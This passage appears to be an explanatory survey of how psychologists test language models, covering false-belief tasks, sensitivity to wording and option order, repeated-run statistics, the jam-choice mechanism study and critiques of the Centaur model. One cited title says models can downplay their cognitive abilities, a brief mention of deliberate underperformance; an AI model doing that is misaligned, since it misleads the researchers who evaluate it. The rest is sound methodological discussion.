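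Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. But a wrong answer can also come from a step that has little to do with beliefs, and some of the altered stories contain a misleading hint. The one with transparent containers still states that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which could suggest that he is mistaken. The hint cannot fully explain the failures, since GPT-3.5 still failed when John looked carefully around the room.

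Kosinski later tested newer models. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports that GPT-3.5-turbo solved 35% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 90%. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), he used forty tasks written for the purpose and judged GPT-4 to be at about the level of a six-year-old.

### Which step goes wrong?

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) added one missing step at a time to the story to find out why the transparent container causes trouble. They ran each of 14 stories 20 times on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and offered two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

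| Added to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

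The models chose the label's answer about four times out of five, so they were not guessing. Explaining that people can see through the container did not help. Stating that the character recognises the contents brought GPT-4 back to the 90% that Kosinski had reported for the ordinary task. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often fails to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

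The last two rows rule out sentence length and the mention of a mental state as explanations for the improvement, because the sentence about recognising the label matched on both and helped very little. Still, telling GPT-4 that the character recognises the contents almost gives away what she believes. The 90% result shows that GPT-4 could use this information when given it, but a person would not normally need to be told.

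After Kosinski's study appeared in a journal, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) published a reply, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They accept that his control trials exclude some simple strategies, but suspect that developers trained newer models on such tasks, because scores rose so suddenly. They propose transparent containers as a test, reasoning that a model trained to spot false-belief stories would report false beliefs where there are none. GPT-4 did this in Pi and colleagues' experiment. But a model never trained on the task could make the same mistake if it failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is inside, so the test does not distinguish explicit training from that failure.

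### Would people pass the altered versions?

Ullman's argument assumes that anyone with a theory of mind would cope with the changes. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. People and models all scored nearly perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. On altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly, as in earlier studies, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations.

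This weakens the case against the models considerably. If people fail an item too, a model's failure on it cannot show that the model lacks something people have. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had followed the familiar script or overlooked a physical fact such as transparency. Some participants may also have read carelessly. The finding doesn't show that the models are human-like, because people and models can fail for different reasons. Researchers who alter a task need to test people on the altered version too, since they cannot assume that everyone would get it right.

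The same study shows how the wording of a question can make a model look less or more capable than it is. In each story of a faux pas test, someone says something hurtful without knowing the relevant facts. For example, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has bought them. The key question is whether the speaker knew those facts, in this case that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is always no. GPT-4 scored below people, usually because it replied that the story did not give enough information. Of 349 replies from the two GPT models, only two stated that the character did know. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right.

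LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original version, with a perfect score in 14 of 15 sessions. But when the correct answer is always "no", a respondent who always answers "no" also gets full marks. Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. They concluded that LLaMA2 had only seemed better, possibly because it tended to assume the speaker didn't know, which means the original test ranked the two models in the wrong order.

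### Asking a model to predict its opponent

Unlike stories, which test whether a model can describe someone else's beliefs, games test whether it can use them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played an "employee" who chose to work or shirk while an "employer" chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated the player's reactions over 150 rounds. The ordinary prompt gave the rules and the history and asked for a choice. A second prompt asked the model to predict the employer's move before choosing.

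| Model | Average points per round, ordinary prompt | Average points per round, asked to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |

GPT-4.1 earned far less than the 67 human players with the ordinary prompt, but its earnings did not differ significantly from theirs with the other prompt. For the three older models, the choice of prompt mattered more in this game than the choice of model. Changing the prompt added between 7 and 9 points for each of them, while the largest gap between them under the same prompt was 5.4 points.

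GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so the higher earnings don't show that the models had become good at predicting their opponent. More varied play may have raised earnings, since the groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more.

Without a special prompt, GPT-5 outperformed human players in a rock-paper-scissors game, adapting its reasoning to opponents of three levels of sophistication. The models chose among the letters J, Q and Z because earlier work had found that the words "rock", "paper" and "scissors" bias their choices.

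### Repeating older tests on a newer model

Many published failures come from models that are now several generations old. Zhong, Song and Li (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities*, reviewed 101 studies in five areas: creative thinking, memory and self-monitoring, reasoning, problem-solving, and theory of mind. They then repeated 10 studies, mostly ones in which models had done poorly, and made small changes to the tasks in four others, in which models had done well. They ran all 14 on ChatGPT-5.4 with its thinking mode off. (The English text is a machine translation and gives the model as GPT-4 in one place, but its account of the retests names ChatGPT-5.4.)

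| Task | Earlier result | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies with letters and number grids | GPT-4 did worse when the format changed | much more stable |
| Simple stories about what characters believe | GPT-4o did better with help separating viewpoints | 92.7% correct without help |
| Ways to drop an egg ten metres without breaking it | about 80% of GPT-4o's ideas were conventional | ideas in all ten categories, fewer of them conventional |
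| Following beliefs in a conversation among several people | GPT-4o was weak | better, but unstable on false beliefs |
| Working back from an action to a belief | earlier models did worse than people | still unstable |
| Grouping words despite misleading links | GPT-4 did far worse than people | still worse than people |
| Judging how easy sentences are to remember | GPT-4o's judgments did not predict people's memory | still failed |

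GPT-5.4, much like GPT-4o, was fairly resistant to anchoring by irrelevant numbers. Anchors with meaningful content still influenced it, though less than they did earlier models. It did well on tasks that involve learning from feedback but, like earlier models, pursued the highest return more consistently than people do.

In four of their studies, Zhong and colleagues made small changes to the tests by rewording questions, reordering material, changing formats or adding distractions. GPT-5.4 scored 82 out of 100 on verbal creativity, 93% on working memory and mental control, 88% on neurocognitive tasks, and 20 out of 20 on stories about what one person thinks another believes. It made most of its errors on tasks that require holding information while updating it, such as the N-back task or remembering items while doing sums.

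The paper's abstract describes a severe decline in performance when tasks change slightly. That fits many of the older studies under review, but not the retests, in which GPT-5.4 mostly handled the changes. The main text gives scores for the altered tasks but not for the originals, so the size of any decline is unclear. The perfect score is also less conclusive than it looks, because a model that was right 86% of the time would get 20 out of 20 in about one attempt in 20. A single model with its thinking mode off also cannot represent all recent models.

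A study by Chani Jung and colleagues explains part of the earlier trouble with beliefs. They asked models separately what a character could see or hear and what the character believed. GPT-4o and other models of its time usually got the first question right but often got the second wrong, because facts that only the reader knew influenced their answers. Pi and colleagues found a similar gap between seeing and recognising.

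### Option order and answer format

A model can also favour an answer because of where it appears. Huang and colleagues found that the order of presentation changed GPT-4o-mini's choice in 30% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B's in 56% and Qwen2.5 72B's in 66%. They ran the models at a temperature of zero, so random sampling is unlikely to explain this. In another group of tests, all three models picked the first option 77–79% of the time.

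A tendency to pick the first option can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model picks the first of two options on 60% of questions, regardless of content, and answers the other 40% correctly. If the researcher always lists the correct answer first, the model will score 100%. If the researcher always lists the typical human error first and the correct answer second, it will score 40% and look strongly biased. Asking every question in both orders gives an average of 70% and reveals the tendency.

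Answer order can also distort comparisons between base and post-trained models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open multilingual models, found that every model in the family favoured the first possible answer, but the effect was weaker in the instruction-tuned versions. Researchers who do not balance the order could mistake that difference for a difference in reasoning. Order can affect false-belief tests as well. In a study that Zhong and colleagues review, moving the options had some of its largest effects on multiple-choice questions about beliefs.

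Changing who holds a belief can also have a large effect. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested whether 24 models could distinguish belief, knowledge and truth. The models did fairly well when the false belief was someone else's. When it was the speaker's own, GPT-4o was right only 64.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 14.4%. The models tended to correct the false statement instead of acknowledging that the speaker believed it. Such corrections are often useful from an assistant, but they are wrong answers to a question about what the user believes.

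A more detailed prompt does not always help. Knipper and colleagues found that added detail reduced the availability bias by up to 14.9% but worsened overattribution by up to 8.8%. The opinions and values that models express are also unstable. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites several audits of moral, cultural and political tests in which changing the order, wording, labels or point of view of the answers affected the results.

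### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand participants

Running a prompt many times does not solve the problem of wording. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model takes the sure option in a certain kind of vignette. Averaged over all reasonable wordings, it does so 50% of the time, but the rate varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For *k* wordings with *n* runs each, the standard error, or typical size of the error in the estimate, is about

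√(10²/*k* + 50²/(*kn*)),

where 50 is the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no answer in percentage points.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 wording, 1,000,000 runs | 1,000,000 | 10.0 points |
| 20 wordings, 50 runs each | 1,000 | 2.7 points |

A researcher who treats the first design as a sample of 1,000 participants gets a standard error of only 1.6 points. That figure is correct for the one wording tested but far too small for a claim about the model's behaviour in general. Extra runs cannot fix this, since they only measure the response to that wording more precisely.

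Human experiments that use a single vignette have the same weakness, although a thousand people differ from one another in ways that repeated runs of one model do not. Psychologists call the underlying mistake the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers treat the items they happened to sample, such as stories, as if they were the only ones that mattered.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of the opposite error. Researchers who take only one answer from each prompt may mistake random variation between runs for an effect of wording. They need several wordings and several runs of each. Pi and colleagues' study comes close to this design, with 14 stories and 20 runs per story. Their statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between stories, and stating that the character recognised the contents improved accuracy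 in 13 of the 14, so a quirk of one story cannot explain the result.

### When the model itself changes

Even the same prompt may not give the same result later, because companies can update or withdraw the models they sell. The table on transparent containers has two empty cells for GPT-3.5 because the version Pi and colleagues had used was no longer available when they wanted to run those follow-up tests. Strachan and colleagues included LLaMA2 partly because the GPT models were closed and kept changing. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model like LLaMA2 can run it again.

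McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, recommend that psychologists prioritize open models and report their methods in a standard way. Some questions require a proprietary model. A study of how ChatGPT advises its users, for example, has to test ChatGPT. To reproduce such a study, another researcher would need at least the exact version, date, settings and full prompts.

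Even with those details, researchers cannot rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 succeeded where GPT-4o had failed. The newer model was the likely reason, because they kept the other conditions as close to the originals as they could. To confirm this, they would have to run the old model under their own procedure, because a small difference in the prompt could account for some of the change, as the double space did in Ullman's experiment.

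## Does a human-like answer come from a human-like process?

A model could give the same answers as people under every wording and on every run, yet produce them by a different process. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by looking for shared interests and the other by making threats. Someone who sees only the discount cannot tell which method a negotiator used.

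Researchers who infer a human-like process from human-like behaviour usually reason that if a certain process causes an effect in people, and a model shows the same effect, then the model has the same process. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls this the ascription fallacy, because other processes may produce the same effect. For example, GPT-4o's change of opinion after it wrote essays about Putin could have come from ordinary text prediction.

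A stronger test uses a situation in which the possible processes would lead to different behaviour. If the model behaves differently from people in that situation, that is evidence against a shared process. A match would rule out some alternative processes, but not all.

### Jam as a treat or a staple

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, built such a test from a theory of human choice that Shleifer had published with Pedro Bordalo and others. Imagine a buyer choosing between a standard jar of jam and a fancy one. According to the theory, the buyer first compares the situation with past purchases to decide what kind of purchase this is. In a farm shop, where the buyer has often bought treats, the jam seems like a treat. In a convenience store, it seems like a staple. The buyer then pays more attention to quality if the jam is a treat and to price if it is a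 staple. The value of each jar is

α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

where α_Q and α_P are the weights that the buyer gives to quality and price. Seeing the jam as a treat raises α_Q relative to α_P, so the buyer becomes more likely to choose the fancy jar.

A simpler process could produce the same result. The farm shop might just add a fixed bonus to anything fancy, without changing how much the buyer cares about price or quality. The table compares the two processes using invented numbers. The fancy jar is 30 points better in quality, and α_Q is always 1.

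| How the buyer sees the jam | Weight on price | Fancy jar's advantage if it costs $3 more | Fancy jar's advantage if it costs $4 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staple | 12 | 30 − 36 = −6 | 30 − 48 = −18 |
| Treat, attention shifts away from price | 8 | 30 − 24 = +6 | 30 − 32 = −2 |
| Treat, fixed bonus of 12 | 12 | 42 − 36 = +6 | 42 − 48 = −6 |

When the fancy jar costs $3 more, the two buyers who see a treat behave identically. They behave differently as the price rises, because each extra dollar reduces the fancy jar's advantage by 8 points for one buyer and 12 for the other. Researchers can therefore learn more about the mechanism from how strongly choices respond to price and quality than from the choices themselves.

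Sun and colleagues applied this idea to 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They used 100 products, each in five versions of increasing price and quality, and asked the models to choose between neighbouring versions in both orders. A sentence before each question suggested that the purchase was either a treat or a staple, in one of five ways. In one, the shopper was paying with a gift card or from an ordinary bank account. In another, the shopper was browsing a page of staff picks or one sorted by price. The researchers also varied the price and quality of the better product, which brought the benchmark to about 140,000 questions.

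The models resembled people on the first test. Every model chose the better product more often after a treat cue than after a staple cue, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a reward had the largest effect, and the gift card had the smallest.

The second test used the ten models whose probabilities were available. In simplified form, Sun and colleagues estimated

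log-odds of choosing the better product = *a* + *b* × *T* + *c* × ln *r* + *d* × *T* × ln *r*,

where *T* is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a staple cue, and *r* is the factor by which they raised the better product's price. A fixed bonus would change the answers only through *b*, while a shift of attention would show up in *d*. They estimated a similar equation for quality.

The predicted human-like pattern was that a treat cue would make a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, while 62% showed one and 12% showed neither. If a coin flip decided the direction of each change, the expected shares would be 25%, 50% and 25%. No model showed both changes for the cue that described the shopper as either considering an upgrade or replacing a worn-out product, so none showed the full pattern for all five cues.

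All the models preferred lower prices and higher quality with both kinds of cue, so they were not answering carelessly. The results also gave some support to the theory's first step, in which the buyer sorts the purchase into a category. When eight example purchases came before a question without a cue, changing them from all staples to all treats raised how often the models chose the better product from 49% to 74%. Cues also had the largest effect on choices that a model was otherwise unsure about.

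Written reasoning produced both predicted changes in all four Qwen3 models for only one cue, which was almost an explicit instruction to focus on either the experience of using the product or the trade-offs. Written reasoning had inconsistent effects with the other cues.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from people's, but that conclusion depends on the theory being right about people. They did not ask human participants the same questions, so we don't know how often people would show both changes with these products and cues. The models were also advising a shopper, who asked "Which option should I choose?", rather than choosing for themselves. An adviser who learns that a customer wants a treat has good reason to recommend the better product, even if the adviser would not buy it. Sun and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that models use the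 cue to infer what the user prefers.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Another approach is to train a model to predict people and then examine what it has learned. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a smaller forerunner of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the tokens that recorded a person's response counted towards the training score, so Centaur learned to predict responses rather than instructions.

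The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular kinds of task, such as prospect theory for risky choice.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
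| Bandit task with three options, a number absent from training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's score on new participants means it typically gave a probability of about 64% to what a person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. It beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. In the three-option task, the cognitive model was a weak baseline, since random guessing would score 1.10.

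These were replay tests, in which Centaur saw the person's earlier choices. Its developers also ran it on three experiments in which it saw its own earlier choices instead. In the horizon task, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and showed a similar amount of directed exploration. In the two-step task, some runs looked like habit, some like planning and some like a mixture, as in people.

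The developers presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the work, called it the first model to do all these types of task "just like a human subject".

### Does Centaur use the task?

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues object that the developers never subjected Centaur to severe tests and that it lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report for *Science* by O'Grady (2025), Bowers says that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and that it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond.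 Centaur fit the recorded sessions in Psych-101 well, but it had not learned the limits of human memory, even though Psych-101 includes a digit-memory task.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. If someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a program that knows this habit but nothing about the task has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options (lower is better). On some tasks, Centaur beat the cognitive models even after Xie and Zhu removed the psychological task. On others, it did worse than the cognitive models after Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices.

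Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested a similar suspicion on the four tasks Centaur had predicted best. They changed the transcripts in three ways.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model | Tasks on which it beat Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions, but the record of events and choices | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same record, with an instruction always to answer "J" | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
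| Only the sequence of choices | 2 of 4 | – |

Llama and the cognitive models received the intact task in these comparisons. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The last row is the strongest evidence for this, because a bare list of key presses contains almost nothing about the task. The other two rows are less conclusive. Without the instructions, Centaur could still infer much of the task from the record, which in one experiment stated how many points the person had won and what the other choice would have earned. The instruction to answer "J" is also an odd test for a model meant to predict a person's choices, because if the record shows that the person keeps pressing other keys, the best prediction is that they will continue. Centaur also did significantly better with the original transcripts on all four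 tasks, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding had removed.

In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that the broader programme is "not refuted" but that Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof. Ding accepts that Centaur has value, but wants researchers to distinguish between performing well and doing so for the right reasons. Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science before publication.

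Binz and colleagues published further evidence in their Psych-201 study, which tested Centaur on new tasks that were not in its training data. Its predictions improved by an average of *d* = 0.28 (standard error 0.10, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.08 to 0.48). Jian-Qiao Zhu, who co-wrote the shortcut paper, was also a co-author of this study. The result makes it unlikely that Centaur had only memorised its training experiments, but it does not answer the objection about choice histories. People may repeat or alternate their choices in many kinds of task, so a pattern Centaur learned from one experiment could improve its predictions in another. Removing the choice histories from the new tasks would show how much of the improvement remains.

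Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether a model needs training on human choices to match Centaur. They gave five general-purpose language models a description of the two-step task, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The comparison is rough because it covered only 300 decisions and the researchers estimated the probabilities by repeating each request 150 times at a temperature of zero, where most repetitions give the same answer. With so few decisions, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the models were equally good.

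### Predicting the same person in another task

If Centaur has learned how people make decisions, someone's behaviour in one task should help it predict what they do in another. Researchers cannot test this with Psych-101 because it does not link participants' data across tasks. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, therefore had 601 people each complete up to six of 12 tasks covering bandits, risk and delay, categories and estimates, and social choices. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Psych-101 as their own version of Centaur, then trained it further on the new data to make Cross-Centaur.

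To check whether Cross-Centaur used information about the individual, the researchers sometimes replaced a person's earlier record with someone else's or removed it. The table gives the average negative log-likelihoods for people who were not in the training data.

| Choices to predict | Same person's record | Another person's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
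| Risk and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Social choices | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

In three of the four groups, most of the benefit of having a record disappeared when the record came from the wrong person. Cross-Centaur had therefore learned something about individuals, although a personal tendency to repeat choices could also carry over from one task to the next.

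After Cross-Centaur had processed a person's bandit choices, its internal activity reflected that person's willingness to take risks in a card game more clearly when the prompt also described the card game. This suggests that the description affects how the model represents the person, but it does not prove that the model uses the information about risk-taking to predict the person's behavior in the card game.

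When Asano and colleagues left whole tasks out of the second round of training, Cross-Centaur beat their version of Centaur on nine of the 12 tasks, mostly by small margins. It also underestimated how much people differed in the one bandit task where they checked this.

### When does prediction become explanation?

The third objection from Bowers and colleagues would apply even if Centaur matched people perfectly. Bowers gives the analogy of an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time although neither explains how the other works. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the same argument, describing Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no cognitive mechanisms.

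Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three achievements: predicting what people choose, giving a plausible reason for the choice, and identifying what caused it. A system can achieve the first two without the third by predicting well and then writing a convincing story about each prediction. To claim the third, Wang argues, researchers must name a specific cause and find evidence that such a system would fail to produce. The jam experiment is set up this way, with a shift of attention as the proposed cause and a fixed bonus as a simpler alternative.

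Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, describe how prediction can help find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule, which weighs the two considerations together, scored 71.7. Centaur helped to show which choices the first rule had missed, but the explanation is the revised rule, which a psychologist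 can read and test.

Other uses do not require an explanation. Musslick (2025) notes that AlphaFold accurately predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A simulated participant could be useful in the same way if it reproduced known effects and continued to work in new experiments. Musslick judges that Centaur is not yet reliable enough for this, and its failure to match people in the 11-20 money request game supports that view.

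Cherep and colleagues defend behaviour as a basis for studying AI agents, as long as researchers look at more than the final result. They cite robot controllers that can only switch a motor fully on or off. These controllers score as well as ordinary ones in standard simulations, but their abrupt movements could damage a real machine. An observer can see the difference in their actions without knowing how the controllers work internally. Behavioural tests can therefore distinguish some strategies, though two systems that behave alike in every test may still work differently.

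Da Pelo and colleagues measure how plausible a system is as a model of the mind. They give half the weight to whether it contains mechanisms from an accepted theory of cognition, and the rest to whether it matches human performance and covers a wide range of abilities. A system with none of the listed mechanisms cannot score much above 0.5 out of 1, however closely it matches people. The weakness is that psychologists often disagree about the mechanisms, so the score depends on whose theory the researchers choose.

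### Counting tokens instead of milliseconds

Response times give psychologists some evidence about process, because two people can give the same answer with different amounts of effort. The Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, relies on response times. In one version, participants sort words with two keys. At first, men's names share a key with words about careers, and women's names with words about family. Then the pairing switches. People who associate men with careers tend to respond more slowly after the switch, and the difference in speed is their score.

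A language model's response time isn't comparable, because it depends largely on the hardware and on how many people are using the model. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), Messi Lee and Calvin Lai therefore gave reasoning models similar pairings and counted the reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o3-mini and most of the other models they tested used more tokens when the pairing went against the usual association. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse, which Lee and Lai link to its tendency to reason about bias and stereotypes.

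Token counts resemble response times in that each token requires more computation, so a longer chain of reasoning is a form of extra effort. But the human test asks people to respond as fast as they can, which leaves little time to control the answer. Reasoning tokens are written deliberation, more like a person thinking aloud. A model may write more because it is checking an unusual instruction or commenting on a stereotype, as Claude apparently did. So the same count could reflect a biased association in one model and an effort to avoid bias in another.

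*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different adaptation of the test, in which a model labels each word in a list with one of two groups. The score is

share of the first kind of word given the stereotypical label + share of the second kind given the stereotypical label − 1.

If a model labels 90% of career words "men" and 80% of family words "women", it scores 0.7, while random labelling scores about zero. This version of the test measures which answers the model gives and treats reasoning as something that may change them, while the other version measures how much the model reasons. Both are based on the same human test, but a model that pairs the words without bias and still writes more about one pairing could score zero on the first and high on the second.

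Centaur's developers used a third substitute for response time, the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions. People usually take longer to choose when they are less certain, so the developers used this uncertainty to estimate people's response times, not Centaur's. The resulting statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's predictions. Those percentages include variation attributed to random effects, typically differences between participants or experiments, so Centaur's uncertainty alone explains less.

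Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. A test that is valid for people may not be valid for a model. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's short-term memory because the digits are gone once the person has heard them. In a language model, the digits normally remain in the text it is processing, so repeating 256 of them is more like copying than remembering. Centaur's result is clearly unlike a human's, but it does not show that Centaur has a human kind of memory with a larger capacity.

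The same problem affects the association test. To show that token counts measure something like implicit bias, researchers would have to test whether the counts predict other behaviour, such as how a model ranks job applicants whose applications differ only in the name. They would also have to test unusual pairings that don't involve social groups, such as flowers with unpleasant words. If a model writes just as much extra text for those, the counts may measure how unfamiliar a pairing is, whether or not it involves a stereotype.
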